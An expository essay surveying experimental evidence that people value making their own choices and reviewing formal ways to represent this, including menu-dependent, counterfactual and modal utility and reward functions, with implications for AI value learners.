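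The least controlled designs let the outcome vary and then subtract its effect. In *The intrinsic value of choice*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017) analysed data from 50 people who repeatedly picked one of two coloured shapes. The right shape won £10 in one block of trials, and the wrong shape lost £10 in another. The experimenters told participants to look for any rules that made some shapes better, but there were none, and everyone was right half the time.

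Participants could then hand each choice to an "artificial advisor", which they knew was a computer algorithm. The screen showed the advisor's success rate and its fee. Guessing on a £10 trial is worth £5 on average, whereas a free advisor that is right 80% of the time is worth £8. The experimenters made delegating the better bet on half the trials, yet participants delegated on only about 29%. They kept the choice nearly half the time when the advisor was the better bet, but handed it over only about 5% of the time when the advisor was the worse bet. These mistakes lost them about £0.70 on average in each of the gain and loss blocks.

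Overconfidence could explain this, since a person who thought they had found the rule would be right to turn down a mediocre advisor. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues asked participants how often they believed they had picked correctly, and found that people delegated too little even by their own estimates. A separate gambling task measured each person's aversion to risk and to losses, and neither predicted how much they delegated.

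Still, the two routes led to different winnings, so the estimate of c depends on how accurately one number, given at the end of a long session, reflects what participants believed throughout. Someone who doubted the advertised success rates or enjoyed guessing would have behaved the same way.

The economists Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz (2014) measured how much people value the right to decide, without asking about their beliefs. In their experiment, a "principal" could keep the right to choose a project and put effort into it, or delegate that right to an agent. They found the point at which each principal was just willing to delegate. At that point, keeping the right and delegating it each amount to a lottery over sums of money, and the experimenters could measure what each lottery was worth to the principal. If she values the lottery from delegating at 115 and the one from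 keeping control at 100, yet finds the two options equally attractive, she values the right itself at 15.

This method subtracts the money more exactly, but the right affected the agent's earnings as well as the principal's. Part of the 15 could therefore reflect a desire for power over someone else. Locke's man need not have that desire, since he only wants to be able to leave.

### Two gambles worth the same

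A better approach is to make the options equally good, so that choosing between them cannot improve the outcome. Freundt, Herz and Kopp did this with lotteries in *Choosing (not) to choose* (2026). Lottery A had a 25% chance of paying 600 points and a 75% chance of paying 1,600. Lottery B was equally likely to pay 600 or a larger sum, X. Each participant chose between A and B ten times while a program adjusted X to find the value that made the two equally attractive to that person. Someone who cared only about the average payout would be indifferent at X = 2,100, and a cautious person would need a higher X.

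The experimenters then offered each participant lottery A and their own matched version of B. Participants could choose between the two themselves or let an anonymous stranger, who received a fixed payment, choose for them. Ten more questions varied the price of choosing from 600 points down to minus 600, where a negative price meant a bonus for making the choice. A person who cared only about the lotteries would refuse to pay even 10 points and would accept any bonus.

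Across 1,422 people in two online experiments, the average premium for choosing was 67 points, or 5% of lottery A's expected payout. About 54% would pay to choose, 19% were indifferent and 27% would pay to have the stranger choose. Those who wanted to choose would give up 14% of the expected payout on average, and those who wanted to avoid choosing would give up 9%. The median premium was 12 points, less than 1%, so a typical participant hardly cared, and people who cared a great deal account for much of the average. The sums were also tiny, since 10 points were worth less than a penny.

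The result depends on participants being indifferent between the lotteries. Among the 743 who kept the choice and then made it, 49.3% took A and 50.7% took B. This even split is reassuring, but it would also appear if half of them slightly preferred A and the other half slightly preferred B. The 49% of the sample whose earlier answers were highly consistent provide better evidence, because the experimenters could locate their indifference point closely. Their average premium was 5.6%, while Freundt and colleagues estimate that picking the better lottery could have gained them less than 1%. The experimenters had already dropped 370 people for whom they could find no indifference point.

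The design also addresses ambiguity aversion, a dislike of unknown odds. A participant doesn't know how the stranger will choose, and might pay to avoid that uncertainty. But if A and B are equally good, the stranger's pick doesn't affect how well the participant does, whatever the odds. If participants feared a bad pick, one would expect distrustful people to pay more, but participants' trust in other people, measured by questionnaire, was unrelated to their premium.

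Freundt and colleagues repeated the experiment with about 120 students in a Swiss laboratory, where points were worth several times as much. The average premium was 43 points, about 3% of the expected payout, and the median was zero. Meemann independently built an experiment on the same principle and also found a positive premium on average. This premium was larger when stakes or risks were higher, and it disappeared under some conditions.

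Feldhaus and colleagues tried to separate the two kinds of value in another online experiment with real payments. They estimated the average intrinsic value of choice at 8.9% of participants' endowments (the money they started with). Freundt and colleagues' 5% is a share of a different quantity.

Everyone who made these payments had been offered the chance to give up a choice. Freundt and colleagues acknowledge that someone who pays to keep a choice might have been happier if they had never been asked and a stranger had picked a lottery for them. The offer itself may make people feel they have something to lose.

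### An extra option nobody would take

Participants in the lottery experiments had no favourite option, whereas Locke's man wants to stay in the room whether or not it is locked. The closest test of his case therefore compares offering people their favourite option alone with offering it alongside a worse one.

*Intrinsic motivation for choice varies with individual risk attitudes* (Munuera, Ribes Agost and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 58 people. On each trial, participants first decided between a "forced" route, on which the computer selected a symbol for them, and a "free" route, on which they picked one of two symbols. They had practised both routes beforehand and learned how often each symbol paid. In one set of trials, the forced symbol always paid, while the free route offered one symbol that always paid and one that never did, so the free route added only the possibility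 of getting nothing.

Participants took the free route on 66% of these trials. They earned slightly less by doing so, because they occasionally picked the worthless symbol. They took it about as often when the rewards were uncertain, and the average over the whole experiment was 64%.

Curiosity is a poor explanation for this preference. When rewards were guaranteed, people had nothing left to discover, and the preference stayed steady across trials, though it should have faded as they satisfied their curiosity. The theory that people come to like whatever they pick, in order to feel comfortable about a close decision, doesn't fit either, because choosing between a guaranteed reward and a guaranteed nothing isn't close. The result does not rule out that people simply found picking a symbol less boring than having the computer do it.

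A second experiment, with 36 new participants, measured how much reward people would give up to have a choice. The better symbol on the free route paid 75% of the time throughout, while Munuera and colleagues increased how often the forced symbol paid.

| How often the forced symbol paid | Trials on which participants took the free route |
|---|---|
| 75% | 68% |
| 85% | 49% |
| 95% | 39% |

They estimate that participants would have been indifferent, on average, when the forced symbol paid 88% of the time, which is 17% more often than the free one. Even in the last row, 32 of the 36 participants sometimes took the free route. When asked, participants estimated the symbols' payment rates fairly accurately, so they mostly knew what they were giving up.

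The 17% is harder to interpret than a single payment for a single choice. Participants made the same small decision many times, and taking the free route on 39% of trials could reflect a stable value, a wish for variety or a habit. The 66% in the trials with certain rewards is more useful because participants gave up almost nothing and the extra option was plainly useless.

In *Freedom Counts*, Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues (2023) studied the same case on a much larger scale, but with hypothetical options. They surveyed 4,902 people in ten countries about sets of hospitals from which a patient could choose. For each of 15 pairs of sets, participants said which set offered more freedom of choice, which contained the best hospital, and which was better overall. If someone thought that set A offered more freedom than set B but no better hospital, and still judged A better overall, the researchers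 counted them as valuing freedom intrinsically.

More than 80% of participants did this at least once, but careless answers alone could produce a figure that high. A person who carelessly favoured freedom in 15% of such comparisons would have an 80% chance of doing so at least once in ten. The share of relevant cases in which participants sided with freedom, 48%, is more informative. Ferreira and colleagues also checked whether random answers, or a wish to keep options open in case tastes change, could explain their results, and concluded that they could not.

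A more basic limitation is that participants gave up nothing by favouring the larger set. They also answered as spectators, according to the published version of *Freedom counts*, and what people think is good for patients in general may differ from what they would want for themselves. The answers are better evidence that people believe choice is valuable than of how much they would give up to have it.

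Szrek and Baron (2007) tested a similar case with insurance. *Formalizing the fundamental Faustian bargain* (DeCaro, DeCaro and colleagues, 2022) reports their finding that people would pay more for a plan when it was offered as one of several options than when their employer had assigned it to them. Because the plan was the same in both cases, this is very close to the definition of c, though an employee might still suspect that an employer picks plans to suit itself.

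### Whether the choice has to do anything

People may like choosing because it usually gets them what they want, and carry that liking into experiments where it gets them nothing. *Distinguishing between intrinsic and instrumental sources of the value of choice* examined this possibility in two experiments with 100 people each. The experiments varied how strongly participants' choices affected the results, measured as mutual information, which is zero when what someone chose can't help you predict what they got and rises as the link gets stronger. Participants clearly preferred to choose, but the preference weakened when their choices had less effect on the results. The paper concludes that people prefer choice largely because they assume it is useful, and argues against the view that they value it purely for its own sake.

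Munuera and colleagues found a more complicated pattern when they loosened the link between actions and results. Participants who had just taken the forced route became less keen to switch to choosing freely. Those who had just chosen freely kept doing so about as often as before, but they stopped adjusting their picks based on whether they had won. The researchers interpret this persistence as an attempt to make up for lost control.

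These experiments show that the premium people place on choice depends on their having some influence over what happens. If an AI offered its user many choices and then acted regardless of what the user chose, the user probably wouldn't value them, at least after noticing. Neither result shows that choice is valuable only as a means, because someone can value real choices for their own sake and still care little for a button that isn't connected to anything.

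Older experiments suggest that people value choosing even when their choice doesn't affect the outcome. *The Value of Choice* (Grüner and Rohde, 2022) describes work by Leotti and Delgado in which participants could receive an outcome at once or after making a second choice. They took the route with the second choice more often, although chance decided the outcome either way. But Grüner and Rohde point out that the choices in this older research had no real consequences for participants, who may have picked the second choice for entertainment.

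### Paying not to choose

Grüner and Rohde ran an experiment on the German Internet Panel, a long-running survey that regularly interviews about 4,000 people, and paid participants according to what they chose. One group picked directly from three lotteries. The other group could either accept a preselected lottery from the same three or take the remaining two and then choose between them. The preselected lottery was more popular in the second group than in the first, whereas it should have been less popular if people enjoyed choosing.

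From these choices, Grüner and Rohde estimated how much each person valued making an additional choice, as a percentage of the preselected lottery's payouts. The average was negative, though about 41% of people had a positive value. Individual estimates ranged from −11% to 8%. People who scored high on the personality trait of openness favoured the preselected lottery more, and people on the political right favoured it more than those on the centre-left did.

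This result is compatible with Freundt and colleagues' positive average, because participants gave up different things in the two experiments. In Freundt and colleagues' experiment, a participant who refused to choose handed the decision to a stranger. A participant who accepted Grüner and Rohde's preselected lottery had looked at all three lotteries and decided on that one, and so only avoided a second step. The negative average is therefore evidence that people dislike extra decisions, but it is weak evidence about whether they would mind losing the power to decide.

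Ferreira and colleagues make the same point about an experiment by Le Lec and Tarroux (2020). Participants said what they would pay for sets of options of various sizes, and later chose an item from the set they had bought. On average, they valued a set less than its best item, which would make the premium negative. But since they chose the sets themselves, their freedom was never at risk. They may have feared picking the wrong item from a larger set.

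People sometimes have good reasons to want fewer options. Toussaert (2018) found that more than a quarter of the participants in a laboratory experiment preferred to remove a tempting option from their menu. They resemble the defender who destroys the means of surrender, but their opponent is their own later self. Consumer research on choice overload has found that large selections attract shoppers but leave them less satisfied with what they pick. Grüner and Rohde note that confusion is a factor when there are many options, so a shopper could value choosing for its own sake and still be worse off with a large selection.

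The difficulty of a task can also reverse the same person's preference about having a choice. DeCaro and colleagues had 77 American undergraduates draw cards worth between 1 and 9 dollars, sometimes under an automated manager that let them choose the deck and sometimes under one that told them which deck to use. In the easy version, participants had to find out which of four decks paid best. In the hard version, they had to discover a long sequence of decks, and most earned less than the typical 5 dollars. The controlling manager did moderately well in both versions.

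After the easy task, 85% of participants preferred the manager that let them choose, but after the hard one, 56% preferred the manager that controlled them. The shift correlated with how capable participants felt and was partly explained by how economically secure they felt. DeCaro and colleagues suggest that losses draw attention to money and away from the value of choosing. Still, 44% preferred to choose even though they were failing at the task.

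In an earlier experiment by DeCaro and others, 64% of participants chose the permissive manager when that manager offered 8 dollars and the controlling one offered 9. When the permissive manager offered 1 dollar instead of 8, 93% chose the controlling one. Most people in these experiments seem willing to give up a moderate amount of money to have a choice, but almost nobody seems willing to give up a large amount.

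### A stranger, a coin or a computer

Giving up a choice usually means giving it to someone else, and people may object more to that person deciding than to losing the choice. Freundt and colleagues ran a version of their experiment in which a coin toss replaced the stranger. Among 195 participants, the average premium fell to 33 points, about half of what people would pay to keep the choice from a stranger. Among the 97 participants whose indifference point was best established, the premium was only 15 points, too small to distinguish from zero with a group of that size.

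About half of the original premium therefore seems to come from not wanting another person to decide. The rest could come from a wish to decide for oneself or a dislike of leaving things to chance. Freundt and colleagues say their experiment cannot separate these explanations. They also point out that someone who tells a coin to decide has arguably made a free choice already. On that view, using the coin doesn't reduce the person's autonomy, so even the lower premium would have little to do with autonomy.

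When two lotteries were equally good, 31% of participants would pay to have a coin choose between them. Agranov and Ortoleva (2017) found that 29% would pay for a random choice between lotteries, and their later work found 40%. Economists can describe this as a taste for mixing, which means preferring a half chance of each lottery to either one alone. People might also be relieved to avoid a decision they could regret.

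Studies of the motives behind the premium disagree about how much other people's interference matters. Meemann had either chance or another person make the decision when participants did not, and found that the main motive was a preference for self-determination. Not wanting others to interfere mattered only when participants stood to lose money. *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020), an experiment in France and Japan, compared the desires for independence from others, power and self-reliance, and found that only self-reliance was significant. These results are hard to reconcile with the large drop in the premium when Freundt and colleagues replaced the stranger with a coin. The tasks differed, and the motives are similar enough that a small change in design could move people from one to another.

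Computers fall somewhere between strangers and coins, because a simple program has no will of its own, like a coin, but can be better or worse than its user at a task. The people who kept guessing at shapes in the 2017 experiment by Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues were turning down an algorithm, so people can place a premium on choosing for themselves even when the delegate is a machine. The experiment did not test delegation to a human, so it is unclear whether people would have resisted a human advisor more. Participants who found the card task too hard, however, were content to obey an automated manager.

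None of these delegates resembled a current AI assistant, which may know its user's tastes and can explain its decisions. If people treat such an assistant as a tool, the coin result suggests they would pay only a small premium to keep the choice themselves. They could instead see it as another mind making decisions about their lives, and then the result with the stranger is the better guide. Experiments could test this by letting people delegate the same decision to a person, a coin or an assistant, all equally likely to choose well.

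### How large the premium is, and for whom

When the options are equally good and a stranger would otherwise choose, the evidence supports an average premium for getting to choose of about 3% to 6% of the value at stake. When a coin flip would decide instead, the premium is between 1% and 2.5%. Freundt and colleagues' estimate is lower than Bartling, Fehr and Herz's estimate for decision rights, which they think is because theirs isolates a single motive and leaves less room for ambiguity or measurement error. This also seems to explain the other larger figures in this literature, including Munuera and colleagues' 17%, which comes from a repetitive task in which boredom could play a part.

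These percentages come from small gambles, and the experiments do not show that people would give up 5% of the value of a job or a medical treatment. The premium does seem to grow with the stakes. The Swiss students' 43 points were worth about 0.22 francs, whereas the online participants' 67 points were worth less than 7 pence. Meemann also found that higher stakes raise the premium. A fixed amount per choice would therefore be a worse model of the premium than a share of the value at stake.

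An average also hides opposing preferences. In the main lottery experiment, giving everyone the choice was worth an average of 67 points per person compared with letting a stranger decide. People who wanted to choose added about 99 points to that average, and people who would have paid to avoid choosing subtracted about 32. Giving the choice only to those who wanted it would raise the average to about 99 points, nearly 50% more.

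It is hard to predict who those people are. In Freundt and colleagues' data, men had a somewhat higher premium than women, as did people who described themselves as willing to take risks. Other personal characteristics predicted little, as did five standard questionnaires, including ones on how much people desire control and how free they feel. Nationality seems to matter more. *A Cross-Country Study of Preferences for Choice Autonomy* (Freundt and Herz, 2025) found the premium widespread in general-population samples from nine countries, with large differences between countries. Within countries, it was higher among people who placed more value on self-reliance and personal identity.

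## Writing these preferences down

People in the lottery experiments gave up a few per cent of the stake to choose for themselves. A value learner can't respect that preference if its utility function ranks only outcomes, because such a function can't represent it. Economists, statisticians and philosophers have proposed functions that also depend on the options a person turned down, the results those options would have had, or the options still available.

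### Options that change what a choice is

A person who eats nothing is fasting if their larder is full and starving if it is empty, but a record of their meals would look the same in both cases. The economist Amartya Sen used this comparison to show that what a person has done can depend on what else they could have done. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), he argued more generally that preferences can depend on the process of choosing, including who does the choosing.

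In another of his examples, a dinner guest who sees one apple left in the basket takes nothing, because taking the last one would be rude. If the basket holds two apples, the same guest takes one. If x is taking nothing, y is taking the first apple and z is taking the other, the guest picks x from {x, y} but y from {x, y, z}. No single ranking of x, y and z can produce both choices, because it would have to put x both above and below y. The choices also fail a standard test of consistency, Sen's condition α, which requires that the best option in a menu still be best after other options are removed.

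The guest's choices are easy to describe with a utility function that depends on the menu, where u(x, A) is the value of choosing x from menu A. If an apple is worth 3, the rudeness of taking the last one subtracts 5, and taking nothing is worth 0, then taking an apple is worth 3 when others remain and −2 when it is the last. The guest therefore takes an apple in the first case and nothing in the second. The choice premium can be added in the same way, as a bonus whenever A has more than one option.

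A menu can also affect a choice by giving information. In another of Sen's cases, someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but goes home if offered a choice of tea or cocaine, because the offer reveals something about the host. Removing the extra option shows how this case differs from the apple case. The visitor would still go home if the host withdrew the cocaine, but the dinner guest would go back to taking nothing if somebody else ate the second apple.

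The weakness of u(x, A) is that it has so many separate values. Ten dishes make 1,023 possible menus, and each dish appears on 512 of them, which gives 5,120 values. Unless the designer adds rules that connect these values, a person's choice from one menu reveals nothing about what they would choose from another.

### Valuing the menu itself

In 1979 the economist David Kreps studied people who pick a menu now and an item from it later, as a diner does when she books a restaurant. Suppose she is equally likely to want fish or steak on the night. The dish she wants will be worth 10 to her and the other one 4. A fish restaurant is worth 7 on average, and so is a steakhouse. A restaurant that serves both is worth 10, because she can wait and see. In general, the value of menu A is

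V(A) = Σ π(s) · max u(x, s)

where s runs over the tastes the person might have later, π(s) is the probability of each, and the maximum is over the options x in A.

Kreps proved that a complete and transitive ranking of menus has this form if it meets two conditions. The first is that adding options never makes a menu worse. The second is that if adding certain options doesn't improve a menu, adding them doesn't improve any larger menu that contains it. The person need not mention any uncertainty about their tastes, because the theorem constructs the possible tastes from the ranking.

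In this formula, an option adds nothing if the person is certain never to want it. If Locke's man could not come to prefer leaving, {stay} and {stay, leave} have the same value for him. If he prefers the open room anyway, his ranking still meets Kreps's conditions, and the formula represents him as someone who might want to leave. The formula cannot represent people who want a temptation removed from their menu, because adding an option never lowers a menu's value.

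Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu took a different approach in 1990. They left later tastes aside and asked which of two menus offers more freedom of choice. They proposed three axioms:

- Any two menus with a single option offer equal freedom, because neither offers a choice.
- A menu of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
- Adding the same new option to two menus does not change which of them offers more freedom.

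These axioms imply that freedom is the number of options. For example, {bus} and {train} offer equal freedom, so {bus, car} and {train, car} do too. {bus, car} offers more freedom than {bus}, so {bus, car, train} offers more than {bus, train}. Repeating such steps ranks every finite menu by its size.

Sen objected that worthless options count fully under this ranking. Three options that a person regards as bad, awful and dismal offer as much freedom as three regarded as good, excellent and superb. Under the same ranking, adding a second bus that differs only in colour increases freedom as much as adding a train. A defender can reply that the ranking measures freedom, not welfare, but Sen thought that freedom itself depends on having options one has reason to value. One repair is to count only the options that a reasonable person might choose, though somebody must decide which those are.

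Counting options and applying Kreps's formula can produce the same ranking of menus. For example, someone might think that each of N options has a 1/N chance of being the only one she will want, and that getting it would be worth 1. By Kreps's formula, a menu of k options is worth k/N to her, so she ranks menus by how many options they contain. A learner that saw only her ranking could not determine whether she values having options or expects her tastes to change.

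### Utility over what would have happened

Statisticians describe the results of different decisions as potential outcomes. Let Y(0) be what would happen to a patient without a drug and Y(1) what would happen with it. The doctor's decision determines which of the two occurs. A standard utility function depends on the decision and its actual result, while a counterfactual utility function depends on the decision and all the potential outcomes, including those that never occur.

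Locke's man is easy to describe in this way. Staying keeps him in good company whether or not the door is locked. Trying to leave would get him home only if the door is unlocked. If he gets 10 for the company and another 1 whenever leaving would work, the unlocked room scores 11 and the locked room 10, though he stays in both.

In *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) asked whether such preferences are coherent. They used the standard of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who showed that a person whose preferences meet four axioms acts as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. The first axiom requires that the person can compare any two prospects, and the second that if they prefer A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C. The third requires that a small enough change in probabilities does not overturn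 a strict preference. The fourth, called independence, requires that someone who prefers one prospect to another still does so after both are mixed, in the same proportions, with the same third prospect.

Koch and colleagues apply the axioms to prospects that give joint probabilities for the decision and all the potential outcomes. On this larger space, preferences meet the four axioms exactly when some counterfactual utility function represents them. This follows immediately from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which applies unchanged to these longer descriptions of what can happen.

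The same preferences can break the axioms if we describe prospects only by what the person receives. Most people choose 3,000 dollars for certain over an 80% chance of 4,000, but a 20% chance of 4,000 over a 25% chance of 3,000. The second choice is the first with both probabilities divided by four, so independence requires people to prefer the same prize in both cases. This is a version of the Allais paradox. The choices make sense if people would hate to end up with nothing after turning down a certain 3,000, since that regret depends on the option they rejected. Koch and colleagues reproduce both choices with a function that gives regret more weight than relief, without breaking any axiom on the larger space.

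### Russian roulette and bail

*Russian roulette* (Gelman and Mikhaeil, 2024) had already described a case in which a counterfactual utility function leads to absurd advice. The case concerns the medical principle "first, do no harm", which some statisticians express by treating a death that a treatment causes as worse than a death it fails to prevent.

A player must fire one of two guns at himself. The old gun would kill him with probability 1/6 and the new one with probability 1/7, independently of each other. The rule scores a switch to the new gun as follows.

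| With the old gun | With the new gun | Probability | Score for switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives | Lives | 30/42 | 0 |
| Dies | Dies | 1/42 | 0 |
| Dies | Lives | 6/42 | +0.5 |
| Lives | Dies | 5/42 | −1 |

The average score is

0.5 × 6/42 − 5/42 = −2/42 = −1/21

so the player should keep the gun that is more likely to kill him.

Koch and colleagues apply the same numbers to a different case. A judge can release an arrestee or impose cash bail, which may mean jail until the trial. The share of arrestees who avoid rearrest is 5/6 with release and 6/7 with bail. If the two outcomes are independent, bail prevents a rearrest in about 14% of cases and causes one in about 12%. A judge who thinks it worse for the state to harm people by coercion than to fail to prevent a crime could reasonably prefer release, even though it leads to slightly more rearrests. The score of −1/21 reflects that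 view.

However, the formula captures only part of the judge's concern. It assigns zero to the 30/42 of arrestees who would have stayed out of trouble either way, even though bail is most plainly an unnecessary burden for them.

Gelman and Mikhaeil also think that the rule can be sensible, but in different cases. They imagine two antidotes for a deadly snakebite. The current one fails for the sixth of the population who have a certain genetic condition, and the new one fails for the seventh who have another, unrelated condition. The probabilities match those of the guns, but here switching would kill particular people whom the current antidote would have saved. With the guns, another spin of the cylinder could turn out differently for the same person. Gelman and Mikhaeil therefore propose turning random results into probabilities before applying the rule. Switching guns raises everyone's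 chance of survival from 5/6 to 6/7, so the score becomes 0.5 × (6/7 − 5/6) = 1/84, in favour of the safer gun.

Koch and colleagues reply that there is more than one way to extend a rule from results to probabilities. If p₀ and p₁ are the chances of surviving with the old and new guns, another way to write the score is 0.5(1 − p₀)p₁ − p₀(1 − p₁), which again equals −1/21. They also show that, with two decisions and under mild conditions, the proposal always leads to the same recommendation as some function that ignores counterfactuals, so the asymmetry it was meant to preserve makes no difference to what anyone should do.

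### Which of these functions data can support

The score of −1/21 assumes that the two results are independent, and a trial of the antidotes could not check this because each patient receives only one of them. Let h be the share of patients whom switching would kill. Switching reduces deaths by 1/42 overall, so it must save a share of h + 1/42, and its average score is

0.5(h + 1/42) − h = 1/84 − h/2

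If the new antidote fails only patients whom the old one would also have failed, h is 0 and the score is +1/84. If the two genetic conditions are independent, h is 5/42 and the score is −1/21. If no patient has both conditions, h is 1/7 and the score is −5/84. In all three cases, a trial would find the same survival rates of 5/6 and 6/7. No amount of such data determines the expected utility, so it is not identifiable.

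Koch and Imai (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, proved which functions avoid this problem. They assume data like those from a randomised trial, in which every decision had some chance of being taken and, among people with the same recorded characteristics, decisions did not depend on the potential outcomes. Researchers can then compare every pair of policies if and only if the function is additive. An additive function is a sum of terms that each involve only one potential outcome, plus a part that is the same for every decision. Averaging the sum requires only the average of each term, which a trial can supply. "Killed by switching" involves two potential outcomes, so the do-no-harm rule is not additive whenever it treats causing a death as worse than failing to prevent one.

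The bonus for Locke's man passes, because it depends only on what leaving would lead to. But Koch and Imai also show that when there are just two decisions, any additive function ranks policies the same way as some standard function. The man gets his bonus whether he stays or goes, so it cancels when he compares staying with leaving and matters only when he compares an open room with a locked one.

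With three or more decisions, an additive function can lead to choices that no standard function would. Koch and Imai describe a judge who can release, supervise or detain an arrestee. To put numbers on this, say that a crime costs 20, supervision costs 7, and detention costs 8 and prevents all crime. The judge adds a regret of 3 for detaining someone whom supervision would have kept out of trouble. Two arrestees, Moss and Reed, would each have a 50% chance of committing a crime if released. Supervision would prevent a crime by Moss half the time and by Reed 80% of the time. The expected losses are:

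| | Release | Supervise | Detain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moss | 10 | 17 | 9.5 |
| Reed | 10 | 11 | 10.4 |

The judge does best to detain Moss and release Reed. A function that scores only the decision and its result cannot lead to these choices, because Moss and Reed are equally likely to offend if released and equally unable to if detained. They differ only in what they would do under supervision, which the judge orders for neither. Koch and Imai interpret functions that also score the outcomes of unchosen options as taking account of how difficult a decision was as well as how it turned out.

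### Cycles, and patients who would have recovered

Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, argue that a doctor who tries to minimise counterfactual harm can end up with circular preferences among treatments. Their example uses three hypothetical ways to manage latent tuberculosis, in which the infection is not yet active.

| Treatment | Results after a year |
|---|---|
| None | 1/6 die, 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis |
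| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 have extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis, 1/2 are cured with side effects |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 have multidrug-resistant tuberculosis, 1/6 are cured without side effects |

The possible results, from worst to best, are death, extensively resistant disease, multidrug-resistant disease, latent disease, a cure with side effects and a cure without them. The doctor changes treatment if the change would help at least as many patients as it harms. Moving from no treatment to strong antibiotics helps at least half of patients, and so does moving from strong antibiotics to weak ones. A doctor who follows the evidence from each trial in turn therefore ends up prescribing weak antibiotics, even though at least two thirds of patients would do better with no treatment. These bounds hold whatever the joint probabilities are. If the doctor instead scores the six results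 from 1 to 6, all three treatments average 3.5 and there is no cycle.

Koch and colleagues trace the cycle to the projection, their term for the step from the larger space back to a ranking of treatments. A menu-dependent projection uses only the options on the current menu, so each pair of treatments is a separate problem and the pairwise rankings can form a cycle. A context-dependent projection starts from a full list of options and uses one function to assign each option a single number, so cycles are impossible.

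The drawback of the context-dependent projection is that an option the person can't have may still affect how they rank the others. In one of Koch and colleagues' examples, option a pays 1 for certain and option b pays 1 half the time. The person values b at its chance of paying, 0.5, but values a at the chance that a third option, c, which they can't choose, would have paid nothing. If c pays a quarter of the time, a scores 0.75 and ranks above b. If c pays three quarters of the time, a scores 0.25 and ranks below b, although a and b themselves are unchanged.

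Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, reject the whole approach as "dangerously misguided". Nobody can observe what would have happened to a patient under the treatment they did not get, and Dawid and Senn think such facts make sense only if the world is completely deterministic. Their simplest objection is that fewer patients recover whenever attention to counterfactuals changes the decision. In one of their examples, 49% of patients recover if treated and 21% if not. These figures show only that treatment benefits between 28% and 49% of patients and harms between 0% and 21%. A doctor who wants as many recoveries as possible doesn't need either range and should treat everyone. Sarvet and Stensrud raise the same objection about deaths in *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023).

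The arithmetic is right. Among 42,000 snakebite victims, keeping the old antidote leads to 7,000 deaths instead of 6,000. Someone who still prefers it must think that avoiding the deaths the new antidote would cause is worth a thousand more deaths overall. Koch and colleagues reply that a statistician's job is to find the best decision for whatever utility function the decision-maker chooses. But a value learner's task is to find out which function its user has, so it would have to ask in a way that made the extra thousand deaths clear.

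### A chance that came to nothing

A hospital has one kidney and two patients, Ann and Bob, who need it equally and have an equal right to it. Many people would rather toss a coin than give it to one of them outright. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond pointed out that this preference is a problem for expected utility. If it is worth 10 for Ann to get the kidney and 10 for Bob to get it, a coin toss between them is worth the average, which is also 10. Changing the numbers doesn't help, because the average of two numbers can't be higher than both.

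Bradley and Stefánsson (2015), in *Counterfactual Desirability*, solve the problem by extending Richard Jeffrey's decision theory. In Jeffrey's theory, the desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the possible worlds in which it is true, weighted by how likely each world is if the proposition holds. Bradley and Stefánsson replace each world with a list that begins with the actual world and continues with the worlds that would have been actual under various suppositions, such as the coin's landing the other way.

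A person can then distinguish Bob getting the kidney on heads when Ann would have got it on tails from Bob getting it on heads when he would have got it either way. If the first, fair outcome is worth 12 and the second, unfair one is worth 10, and likewise for Ann, tossing the coin is worth 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 12 = 12, which is more than the 10 from giving the kidney to either patient outright. The same method handles the Allais paradox, because winning nothing can be worse when a different choice would have guaranteed a prize.

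These preferences conflict with what Bradley and Stefánsson call ethical actualism, the view that only what actually happens matters. The philosopher John Broome expressed its appeal by asking how something that never happens could affect the value of something that does. Bradley and Stefánsson distinguish this view from separability, which requires a person to value what would happen if a coin landed heads independently of what would happen if it landed tails. They prove that maximising expected utility, as they define it, requires both.

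It also requires some strange beliefs. Suppose a prize is in one of two boxes, and you open one and find it empty. You then know that you would have won by opening the other, but Bradley and Stefánsson's version of expected utility requires you to treat what you found as independent of what you would have found in the other box. They conclude that rational people need not maximise expected utility.

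Their theory represents a concern for fairness but, as they acknowledge, doesn't explain why a lost chance has moral value. The simple version they use also assumes that there is always a definite answer to what would have happened, and Dawid and Senn deny something close to this.

### Rewards for what remains possible

An ordinary reward function depends only on the current state and action. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, consider the instruction to stay able to return to the start at all times. A robot can obey it without ever going back, so a record of where the robot went does not show whether it obeyed. They define a modal reward as a function

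R◇(s, a, τ)

where s is the state, a is the action and τ is the transition function, which gives the probability of each next state after each action. In one of their examples, the robot gets 1 for reaching a goal and −1 if it ever enters a state from which it can't reach the start. Working out the penalty requires τ, because τ determines which states lead back.

Suppose the robot fetches parcels from a cellar. In one house the cellar door opens from both sides, and in another it locks behind the robot. The modal reward penalizes entering the cellar only in the house where the door locks. An ordinary reward can match it in each house separately, with 0 for entering the cellar in the first and −1 in the second. But if the state is just "in the cellar" in both houses, a single ordinary reward has to use the same number for both.

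Skalse and Abate prove a general version of this. For any modal reward and any fixed environment, some ordinary reward ranks all policies in the same order. One can construct it by calculating the modal reward for that environment and writing down the results. But no ordinary reward gives the right order in every environment unless the modal reward is "vacuous", which they define as being matched by some ordinary reward everywhere. This half of the theorem is therefore true almost by definition. Examples like the cellar make it important because they show that reasonable instructions are not vacuous.

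Skalse and Abate require a match for all policies, not just the best one, because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy. They also argue that a match in one environment isn't enough. Somebody would have to list every state from which the robot can return, which requires detailed knowledge of an environment the robot is supposed to explore. If engineers trained the robot in a simulation where all doors open from both sides, it would go into the real cellar and get stuck. The objection is weaker for a robot that learns a model of its surroundings, since it could work out for itself which states lead back, but it would then be using a modal reward.

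Skalse and Abate note that most algorithms that learn rewards from people still fit an ordinary reward function. If a person avoided the cellar because of its lock, the robot could therefore learn to avoid cellars.

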